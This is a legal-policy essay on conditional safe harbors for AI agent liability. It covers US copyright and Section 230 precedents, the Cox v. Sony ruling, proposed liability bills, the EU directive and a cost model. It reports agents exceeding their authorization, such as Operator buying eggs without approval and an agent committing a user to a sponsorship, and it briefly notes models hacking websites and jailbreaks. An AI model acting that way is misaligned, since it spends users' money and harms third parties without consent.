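# Conditional safe harbors for AI agents: making legal protection depend on safety practices

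## What a conditional safe harbor is and who can be sued over an AI agent

A conditional safe harbor is a legal rule that limits a company's liability, but only while the company follows stated practices. US copyright law has had one for websites since 1998. In 2025, legislators in California and the US Congress proposed others for AI developers. The idea is particularly appealing for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying things, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step instruction. For example, a company might record everything its agent does and require a person's consent before the agent spends money. In return, the company would face fewer or weaker lawsuits if the agent still caused damage.

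AI agents can cause very ordinary damage. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, spent $31.43 on eggs. The user, Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler, had logged it into his grocery account but had never approved a purchase. OpenAI had anticipated this risk, and according to its *Introducing Operator*, the agent was supposed to ask for approval before submitting any order, but this time it didn't. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the same failure might have let through a much larger payment. Who pays for such a loss depends on what each party controlled.

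### The parties behind an agent

Up to five parties can have a hand in a purchase like this one, and each is a possible defendant.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer (trains the underlying AI model) | How reliably the model follows instructions, asks before acting and refuses unlawful tasks |
| Agent developer (builds the software that turns the model into an agent) | Which tools the agent can reach, its spending limits, its approval steps, its records |
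| Deployer (puts the agent to work or offers it to users) | The job the agent gets, the customers it deals with, how closely staff watch it |
| User | The instruction, the passwords and payment details, the choice to supervise or walk away |
| Website acted upon | Whether agents may enter, the terms of sale, the text the agent reads on the page |

In the egg purchase, OpenAI was the model developer, agent developer and deployer, but different companies often fill these roles. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount, a British Columbia tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, so the deployer bore the loss. The ruling is weak authority for an American court considering an agent's actions, because it came from a Canadian tribunal and concerned bad advice.

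Legal writers assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions to different parties. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the agent, which it treats as a coordinating wrapper, from the model provider and the independent software tools the agent calls. It assigns the main responsibility to the wrapper, as a stand-in for its designer, even when a tool returned false results. The user is still responsible for choosing to use the whole arrangement. *Acting with AI* (2026) focuses more on the particular interaction. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent for introductions at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The user's liability depends on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the means, and a general request for meetings should not count as approval. The developer, tool provider or deployer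 may be liable instead if they let the agent negotiate and commit money with no spending cap and no confirmation.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts Operator's risks by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that works against the user. Such a website might plant text that redirects the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and would be a wrongdoer like any other. A grocery site that fills an agent's order in good faith is closer to a bystander. It can keep agents out, and Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that some retailers ban them.

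Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide to the payment rules, finds that the law is largely settled between user and bank. Users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are liable for the resulting payments unless they had told the bank that they were withdrawing permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Credit card users have more protection, because federal rules let consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant, though a bystander, then absorbs the loss. The statutes don't settle who is liable between the user and the company that provides the agent, so judges have to apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

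Approval steps make such disputes rarer but don't end them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. But the industry wants to move past per-purchase checks. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, describe Visa's enthusiasm for agents that pay without human approval, and Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects the checks to disappear and thinks they should. Complaints would then be about the agent's judgment. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 vacation budget books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend, although the user authorized the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the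 options or the payment company, and Wagman finds no rule for deciding who bears it.

### An exchange of protection for conduct

A safe harbor is one way to settle part of this in advance. The company is protected from some claims in exchange for conduct that the public might not otherwise get or could not otherwise check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) models safe harbors of this kind on existing regimes for self-reporting. Under those regimes, an organization that audits itself, promptly discloses violations and corrects them can receive lighter penalties or immunity, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

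However, exchanging legal protection for safety practices disadvantages the people an agent later harms. They have no say in the exchange, and they can no longer sue or can sue only on worse terms. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that only a small minority of commenters on the agency's AI accountability inquiry discussed safe harbors. Some of them doubted that AI companies should have one for harms connected with their systems.

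Protection comes in four forms, and they differ a good deal in what they leave the injured person.

- Immunity is complete protection from a class of claims, whatever the company's fault within the protected scope. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, would give it to developers for errors their AI makes in the hands of licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so long as the developers publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct.
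- An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant raises it and proves it. California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, offered one in personal-injury and property-damage suits to developers that passed a private certification.
- Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the defendant was careful until the plaintiff proves otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests this for the largest harms: full protection below some threshold, for instance $500 million in property damage, and only a presumption above it.
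- A damages cap leaves the claim alone and limits the award. California has capped pain-and-suffering awards in medical malpractice cases since 1975.

The form of protection is separate from the conditions attached to it. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act is the standard example of conditional protection. A website that hosts uploads is shielded from damages for its users' copyright infringement only as long as it removes material after a valid complaint, closes the accounts of repeat infringers and meets some further requirements.

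Section 230, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996, has few conditions. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posted, and the site keeps that protection even if it ignores every complaint. Its main exceptions are for certain types of claim, such as those involving federal crimes or intellectual property, and depend little on the site's conduct.

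### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

How much any of these forms of safe harbor protects a defendant depends on the kind of claim brought. Most claims over accidental harm fall under tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongly cause. Three kinds of tort liability matter for AI agents.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as professionals, owe this duty to their customers and perhaps to third parties. Many cases would depend on causation. A developer can argue that someone else's act broke the chain between its conduct and the harm, for example when a user jailbroke the model, which means tricking it past its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that argument only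 for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame the users who got past them. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a user's failure to step in cannot excuse the developer if the developer's design hides what the agent's sub-agents are doing, because the user's inaction is a foreseeable result of that design.

The user's own carelessness can also reduce or rule out an award. Fowler, for example, had logged the agent into his account. Most states reduce an award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, and many refuse any award once that share reaches about half. Haykel notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing.

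Proving carelessness also requires a standard of care to measure the company against, and Haykel finds no clear one for agents. This is an argument for safe harbors, because a list of required practices would give courts something to go by. But a legislature that writes the list too early fixes a low standard in law.

Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. The defect can be in how the maker built a particular item, in the design of the whole product line, or in missing warnings. For design defects, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was feasible at reasonable cost, which in practice is close to a negligence test. An agent that can complete a purchase without a working approval step is an easy candidate for a design defect. But US courts have usually classed standalone software as a service, which product liability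 doesn't cover. Haykel thinks agents weaken the case for that treatment, which rested partly on the difficulty of tracing real-world harm to software. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that scholars have proposed applying product liability to agents and making companies give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense, but it finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

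Product liability also generally excludes misuse that the manufacturer could not reasonably foresee. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reduces the current law to two questions: how much the user controlled the output, and how far the developer could foresee the uses and harms. Courts can usually find somebody responsible when the answer to at least one of them is clear. When a chatbot drafts a contract, the user reads and edits the draft, so the user is the obvious one to blame for its errors. An agent can make both answers unclear, because the user did not choose the individual steps and the developer could not have listed them beforehand.

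Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. It traditionally applies to activities such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. At least one legal scholar, Renee Henson, has proposed extending it to AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In 2024, the NTIA listed whether AI should come under strict or fault-based liability as an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is still uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal with AI harms, partly because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

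A drafter who ignores these distinctions can give companies protection that is no use to them or is of the wrong kind. A presumption of reasonable care doesn't help a company against a strict liability claim, because liability doesn't depend on care. It may help less than it seems to against a negligence claim, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Its value there depends on how much evidence the statute requires to overcome it. A shield against tort claims alone would barely affect the egg purchase, because American courts generally leave purely financial losses of that kind to contract law, and the payment rules also apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protection from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, but explicitly leaves in place duties under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights law.

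### Why an agent is not like a hosted post

The best-known American safe harbors protect companies that host what other people say. An AI agent differs from a hosted post in ways that matter for nearly every clause a drafter might borrow from those laws.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models, "copilots" that produce content on request, with AI agents, "autopilots" that take a series of steps toward a goal under limited supervision. A defamatory post does harm when people read it, but an agent that makes a payment or deletes a file changes someone's position immediately, even if no one is looking.

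Some of those changes are permanent. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be easily reversed within minutes. The other five either couldn't be fully undone or might have had serious consequences. In one case the agent emailed the wrong person, and in another it put a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation, and on a set of 607 risky tasks it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Newer agents may well do better than this early one, but even a small miss rate matters when nobody can undo the action. Removing material after a complaint works for copyright because the material is still there, but a completed bank transfer can't be removed in the same way.

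The largest difference is that an agent's conduct comes from the company's own system, while a website hosts posts that strangers wrote. The usual argument for protecting websites is that they cannot review everything strangers write. An agent's user supplies a goal, sometimes a malicious one, but the model and the software built around it determine the steps. The companies that made the model and the software, which may be the same company, can add an approval step, cap spending or cut off a tool before the agent acts. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of them than of a host, though no developer can yet make an agent fully reliable, as the egg purchase showed.

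Anyone drafting a safe harbor for agents has to make several decisions in order. The first step is to work out what each party could have to pay without a safe harbor, since protection from claims that would fail anyway does nothing for safety. The drafter then needs to consider how copyright's conditional rule and Section 230 have worked, and how much of the process of complaints and account closures can carry over to systems that act. The next step is to choose the required practices: which records an agent must leave, when it must stop for consent, and which tasks it must refuse. Somebody has to set the standard for those practices and check that companies meet it. The strength of the protection and the events that end it should be decided after these conditions are set, because until then the drafter can't know what companies would have to do in return for protection. The finished clause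 should then be tested against real incidents, including the one involving Fowler's eggs.

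## Estimating the liability that protection would remove

A party's baseline liability is what it would have to pay if there were no safe harbor. A copyright case the Supreme Court decided in March 2026 shows how an established safe harbor can lose most of its effect when that liability shrinks.

### How copyright's safe harbor lost its backing

The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, some of whom shared music illegally. Suing individual file-sharers did little to reduce piracy, so Sony and other music companies turned to MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal copying to internet addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of illegal copying.

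Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice. Further notices led to temporary cutoffs, and a subscriber with 13 notices could lose all service. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury sided with the music companies and awarded them $1 billion.

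Section 512 protection depends on reasonably implementing a repeat-infringer policy. An earlier court decision had ruled that Cox couldn't rely on this protection for the period in question, so the case depended on whether Cox would be liable without a safe harbor.

All nine justices said it would not. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Plaintiffs can show this intent by proving either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that particular customers infringe and doing too little about it is not enough. Ochoa observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals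 courts had used for over 50 years.

Sony objected that this reading would make the safe harbor pointless, since Congress would have had no reason to protect providers that cut off repeat infringers if providers could keep serving them without risk. The majority replied that the statute only creates defenses. It cited section 512(l), under which a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor doesn't count against its argument that it did not infringe. Cotropia and Gibson (2023) had described the statute similarly three years earlier, as identifying safe conduct and leaving the courts to decide what infringes.

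Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought that the majority's rule made the safe harbor obsolete. In her account, Congress did not know in 1998 how far providers' liability for users' infringement extended, so it offered them a bargain in which they would take reasonable steps against piracy and wouldn't have to answer for every instance of it. A provider that faces no liability for knowingly serving infringers has no reason to accept that bargain. It could even sell a connection to a customer who says that another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing in the future under this rule.

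Her account of the incentives is persuasive, and the majority didn't really contest it. But "obsolete" may be slightly too strong. Providers can still face vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could have supervised the infringer. Cox escaped that claim in the appeals court only because it earned nothing directly from the piracy. In its summary of the ruling, *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*, the law firm Cooley still advises providers to maintain reasonable policies. The ruling may also be good copyright law, and Cotropia and Gibson (2026) call it a welcome corrective in *Getting Online Copyright Right*. Even if they are right, it could still remove the reason companies had for following a safe harbor's conditions.

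The case implies that if a safe harbor for agents only says when companies are protected, courts won't necessarily hold them liable when they aren't. If the liability comes from judge-made law, judges can also narrow it decades after the legislature enacted a safe harbor that relies on it. A drafter who wants the incentive to last can write the underlying duty into the same statute.

The ruling doesn't directly limit most claims over agents, though. Cox supplied a connection and couldn't control what people did with it, whereas a company that designs an agent can face a claim over its design. The closer parallel is deliberate misuse, such as a user directing an agent to commit fraud. Sotomayor's opinion reviews two recent Supreme Court cases on aiding and abetting, one against social media platforms over terrorist content and one against gun manufacturers over sales to Mexican cartels. Both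 failed because the plaintiffs didn't adequately allege that the defendants meant to help the wrongdoers. An agent company would make the same argument, but under Sotomayor's approach it would be in a weaker position than Cox if it kept serving an account that it knew was committing fraud. She relied on Cox's ignorance of who was infringing, since Cox could identify only a household or a coffee shop, while an agent company can usually see which account gave the instruction.

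### What victims can recover today

Baseline liability depends both on what the law allows and on whether victims notice the loss, trace it to an agent, decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble and win. Suppose that 60% of victims trace their loss to the agent, half of those sue, and half of those who sue win. The company then pays for only 15% of the incidents, although it loses half the cases that reach a decision. In this example, a drafter who looked only at court results would overestimate the liability by a factor of more than three. The percentages are invented, and no one has good figures for agents yet.

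A company's likely liability depends heavily on the size of the loss and the type of victim. Someone who loses $31.43 on eggs is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but a business whose systems an agent has damaged may have large losses, lawyers and technical records. Terms of service can also reduce what customers recover, by capping damages or sending disputes to arbitration, but they usually don't bind outsiders who never agreed to them. A company could therefore face substantial liability to outsiders even if it faces almost none to its users.

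Negligence is the most widely available claim, but its value is hard to estimate because there is no settled standard of care. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both support civil cases over AI. He also praised the common law for adapting to new situations. That flexibility lets a judge find an agent company careless without waiting for a statute, but it also makes the finding hard for either side to predict.

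This uncertainty can make a safe harbor attractive even where the average payout is low. A company that fears one enormous verdict may pay for safety practices to remove that possibility, much as people buy insurance. But a company that believes the courts will never hold it responsible will skip them. The incentive therefore depends on the liability that companies expect, which may differ from what they would pay.

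Product liability can give the plaintiff a stronger claim where an agent causes physical injury or damages property, but it still has gaps for software and purely financial losses. Where a design-defect claim is available, it should become more likely to succeed as safety practices spread. If most competing agents stop for approval before deleting files, a plaintiff can easily show that a safer design was feasible. The baseline liability therefore changes with industry practice, and a safe harbor that gets many companies to adopt a practice may raise the liability of those that don't.

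### Bills that would raise the baseline

Several proposals in Congress would make agent companies easier to sue. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the bill as a way to classify AI systems as products, which would settle the argument over whether software counts as one. The bill's definition includes systems that take actions as well as those that make predictions, so it would cover agents.

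A developer could be liable on four grounds: a carelessly chosen design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. For a design claim, the victim would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The last ground is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer "exercised all possible care."

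The bill would especially help people with small financial losses. It counts financial injury as harm, allows class actions and lets successful plaintiffs recover reasonable attorney fees. It would also ban terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. In a case like Fowler's, the user might not need to prove carelessness, because the bill treats a material promise about a product as a warranty. If a court accepted OpenAI's statement about getting approval before placing orders as a warranty, the user would only have to show that the agent broke the promise and that this caused the loss.

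The AI LEAD Act contains no safe harbor for companies with good safeguards. If a product violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. If the product complies, the court may take that into account but can still find a defect. The provision on compliance wouldn't cover voluntary standards, though following one could help a developer argue that it took reasonable care.

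Deployers would face less liability, mainly in cases where they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss a deployer on request if the developer was a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer couldn't be made to pay for the harm, the deployer might have to pay instead and then seek reimbursement from the developer. A safe harbor would therefore give deployers little extra protection when the agent's developer is a solvent American company, but much more when the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction.

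The bill would also override state laws that conflict with it, while allowing states to give stronger protection against harm. A state safe harbor could still block claims under state law where it didn't conflict with the bill, but it couldn't block the new federal claim. A company that had paid to adopt the state's required practices could then face much the same lawsuit in federal court.

A second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies. Reports disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*,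 wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest description of the bill, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. Operators, the people or companies running the agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage.

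On this description, the bill comes close to giving careful developers a built-in defense, because a developer with reasonable safeguards wouldn't meet the conditions for liability. Unlike a safe harbor, it has no list of safeguards set in advance, so a developer would learn only in court whether its precautions were good enough. The final wording matters because Roll Call reports Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design and deployment, and recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. That is considerably harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions. A drafter should also check who has to prove whether the safeguards were reasonable.

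A safe harbor against civil suits would not prevent criminal prosecution, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. But prosecutors may have trouble establishing criminal liability. Ohm told the subcommittee that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths connected with such attacks.

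Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a third proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise describes a draft meant to help people harmed by AI seek damages. A safe harbor needs the most care where it affects third parties, because they never chose to use the agent. The first thing to check in the draft's text is whether it would excuse a developer with good safeguards. If it would, a separate safe harbor might duplicate that defense; otherwise, the draft could create the liability that gives developers a reason to qualify for one.

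The White House has relied on voluntary commitments and urged restraint on regulation, partly to compete with China. On September 29, 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed what President Trump called a "morally binding" commitment. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes controls and audits that companies should implement. A court can't directly enforce a moral commitment, though a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does. With few binding rules in place, this approach relies heavily on lawsuits to hold companies to account. A safe harbor would therefore weaken one of the few legal checks on agents, and its conditions would need to achieve at least as much as the lawsuits it removed.

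Section 230 may also limit the baseline. If courts decided that it covers what an AI system produces, some claims would fail regardless of the company's safeguards.

### The European comparison

The European Union is raising baseline liability for defective software without adding a safe harbor. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products newly placed on the EU market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude this liability.

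The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case, and it must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim can get the same presumption by showing that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to evidence from the other side, but they usually get no comparable help proving a defect.

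Good safety practices don't give a company a general defense under the directive. Complying with the law excuses a company only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may limit that defense. A software maker can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it caused the defect with an update or failed to supply a necessary safety update, because it still controls the product through updates.

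The directive covers less than the AI LEAD Act. It compensates only individuals, for death, personal injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. A consumer whose agent deleted family photographs might recover the cost of restoring them, but a consumer whose agent bought unwanted eggs, or a company that an agent hacked, would need another kind of claim. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence-type claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. An American state therefore can't assume that the EU rules will encourage agent companies to follow its safe harbor, because those rules don't cover many of the losses agents cause, and a state's promise of protection has no effect in a European court.

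### When a safe harbor changes behavior

A simple model shows why the size of the baseline matters so much. Suppose an agent service causes 10 incidents a year, each costing a victim $50,000, for a total harm of $500,000. The practices that a safe harbor requires would cost the company $100,000 a year and reduce the incidents to six, which lowers the harm to $300,000. Society gains if the company adopts them, because they prevent $200,000 of harm for $100,000. Suppose also that the safe harbor removes 90% of the company's liability.

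Let *p* be the share of victims who win full compensation. The company has three options, with these yearly costs:

- Skip the practices: $500,000 × *p*
- Adopt the practices with no safe harbor: $100,000 + $300,000 × *p*
- Adopt the practices and join the safe harbor: $100,000 + 10% of $300,000 × *p*, which is $100,000 + $30,000 × *p*

| Share of victims who win | Skip the practices | Adopt them, no safe harbor | Join the safe harbor |
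|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | $115,000 | $101,500 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $190,000 | $109,000 |
| 60% | $300,000 | $280,000 | $118,000 |

When victims win only 5% of the time, the company stays out of the safe harbor, because it would have to spend $100,000 on the practices to avoid an expected $25,000 in damages. More generous protection wouldn't change this, since even complete immunity is worth $100,000 to the company only if *p* is above 20%. A legislature would then have to raise liability or require the practices.

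At 30%, the safe harbor works as its supporters hope. Without it, the company would skip the practices and pay $150,000. Joining costs $109,000, so the company joins, and there are four fewer incidents a year. The remaining victims bear part of the cost, since each receives an average of $1,500 instead of $15,000. Victims' total uncompensated losses still fall from $350,000 to $291,000 because there are fewer incidents.

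At 60%, the company would adopt the practices even without the safe harbor, since adopting them costs $280,000 and skipping them costs $300,000. Joining the safe harbor therefore reduces what victims receive from $180,000 to $18,000, and lets the company keep the other $162,000, without preventing any more incidents.

On these numbers, the company joins once *p* exceeds about 21%, and above 50% it would have adopted the practices anyway. Between those figures the safe harbor prevents incidents, but above about 43% the compensation victims lose as a group is worth more than the harm they avoid. The safe harbor therefore both changes the company's behavior and leaves victims better off overall only when between roughly 21% and 43% of them would have won.

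Less generous protection can sometimes be enough for a company to join. At 30%, the company would join even if the safe harbor removed only 45% of its liability. It would then pay $149,500, just below the $150,000 it pays without the practices, and victims would receive $49,500 instead of the $9,000 they receive under a 90% reduction. The larger reduction brings no additional safety in this example.

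The model assumes that the company cares only about its average yearly cost, knows all the figures, and adopts either every practice or none. It also assumes that customers don't leave after an incident, no regulator imposes fines, and lawsuits cost nothing to defend. The last assumption is especially unrealistic. Suppose that every incident leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $10,000 to defend. At 5%, skipping the practices would then cost $125,000. If the safe harbor ended cases before the company spent anything on lawyers, joining would cost $101,500, and the company would join after all. But if it had to fight each of the six remaining cases to prove that it qualified, joining would cost $161,500, and it would stay out.

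The model also assumes that victims win equally often whether or not the company was careful. That fits strict liability but fits negligence less well, because a careful company should win more of its cases. Suppose that victims win 30% of the time against a company that skips the practices and 10% of the time against one that adopts them. Without a safe harbor, adopting them then costs $130,000 ($100,000 for the practices plus $30,000 in expected liability), which is already less than the $150,000 cost of skipping them. The safe harbor that worked when victims won 30% of the time in both cases would now only reduce their expected compensation, from $30,000 to $3,000. Negligence law already rewards good practices where courts reliably recognize them, so a safe harbor has more to add where companies doubt that courts will.

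The real figures for agents are unknown, and they will differ between a user whose agent made a small unwanted purchase and a hospital whose network an agent damaged. A drafter can still estimate a range for each main type of claim and check whether the safe harbor would change what companies do at both ends of that range. Where claims rarely succeed, lawmakers need to create a clear duty or increase liability before a safe harbor can help. If companies already take care because of a type of claim, the drafter should leave compensation for it unchanged. The drafter should also revise the estimates whenever the law changes. If Congress passed a bill that raised victims' chances of success from 30% to 60%, a safe harbor that had been preventing incidents could start saving companies money without preventing any, even if its wording stayed the same.

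## How copyright's notice and repeat-infringer rules work, and how they have performed

Section 512 comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The Supreme Court's Cox ruling has since removed much of the liability that Section 512 protects companies from, but websites still follow its procedures every day. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls it a "grand bargain" between copyright owners and internet companies. Nearly three decades of court cases and millions of archived notices show how both sides have behaved under it.

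### The procedure, step by step

Section 512 protects four activities: carrying data, as Cox did; storing temporary copies to speed up delivery; hosting what users upload; and linking to material, as a search engine does. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets separate conditions for each. Hosts and search engines have to remove material or links after a valid notice, while a company that only carries data doesn't. Companies doing any of the four need a repeat-infringer policy. Section 512 protects them from having to pay money, including the other side's legal fees, but a court can still order a host to take down particular material or close a particular account.

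To qualify for protection, a host must name a contact for complaints on its website and in the Copyright Office's directory. It loses protection if it knows about a specific infringement, or about facts that make one apparent, and doesn't act promptly. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a site that hosts users' posts. Her notice needs a signature, the name of the work, the location of the copy, her contact details, and a statement that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. She must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner. The perjury clause covers only her authority to complain, not her claim that the picture infringes.

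A seriously incomplete notice doesn't count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. But if the photographer has identified the work and the copy and said how to reach her, the host has to contact her or otherwise help her complete the notice. If the host ignores her, the notice can count as evidence that it knew.

The host must then remove the picture "expeditiously", a word the statute doesn't define, and promptly tell the user who posted it. The user can reply with a counter-notice, which must identify the picture, give the user's name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The user must also state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture 10 to 14 business days later, unless she has sued by then. A lawful post can therefore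 stay offline for two weeks even if nobody defends the complaint.

Both the photographer and the user risk something by lying, but only the user's sworn statement is about the main issue in dispute. The user must also give personal details to someone who may sue them, which is a good reason for an anonymous critic to give up.

The host's incentives favor removal. It may owe damages for infringement if it leaves the picture up after a valid notice, but the user can't successfully sue it for removing a lawful picture if it acted in good faith and followed the counter-notice steps. A host that ignores a counter-notice loses only its protection from the user's lawsuit, and the user would still need a legal claim against it. The site's terms may rule out such a claim, since many sites reserve the right to delete whatever they consider unlawful.

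Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that content is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to the people injured as a result. The word "knowingly" makes the penalty hard to use. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that before sending a notice, copyright owners must consider fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. But under the same ruling, an owner who honestly but wrongly concludes that a use is unlawful isn't liable.

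Section 512 doesn't make protection depend on searching for infringement. The one exception is for "standard technical measures", such as a digital marker that copyright owners could attach to their works and websites would have to respect. To qualify, a measure must come from a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers and not impose substantial costs on providers. In 2020, after the condition had been in force for more than 20 years, the Copyright Office reported that no technology had met this definition. The condition had required nothing because it depended on an agreement that providers had little reason to make.

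### What courts accept as a repeat-infringer policy

A service must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its users about the policy. The statute doesn't define how many infringements make a repeat infringer or how soon the service has to act. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on the question within six weeks of each other in 2018, on very different facts.

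In the first case, BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox four years before Sony did. The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications* (2018) shows that Cox's elaborate 13-notice policy posed little threat to subscribers. They could lift the early restrictions by clicking an acknowledgment and the later suspensions by calling a technician, and even after the thirteenth notice Cox only considered termination. Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day, capped the number it would accept from each copyright owner in a day, and reset each subscriber's count every six months.

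Internal emails showed that until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it had terminated for infringement. The manager in charge called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and explained that it let Cox collect a few more weeks of payments. When Cox stopped reactivating subscribers, terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Over the following two years, it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but only 21 terminations. At least 17 of those were for unpaid bills or for excessive use of bandwidth, which had a three-strike limit.

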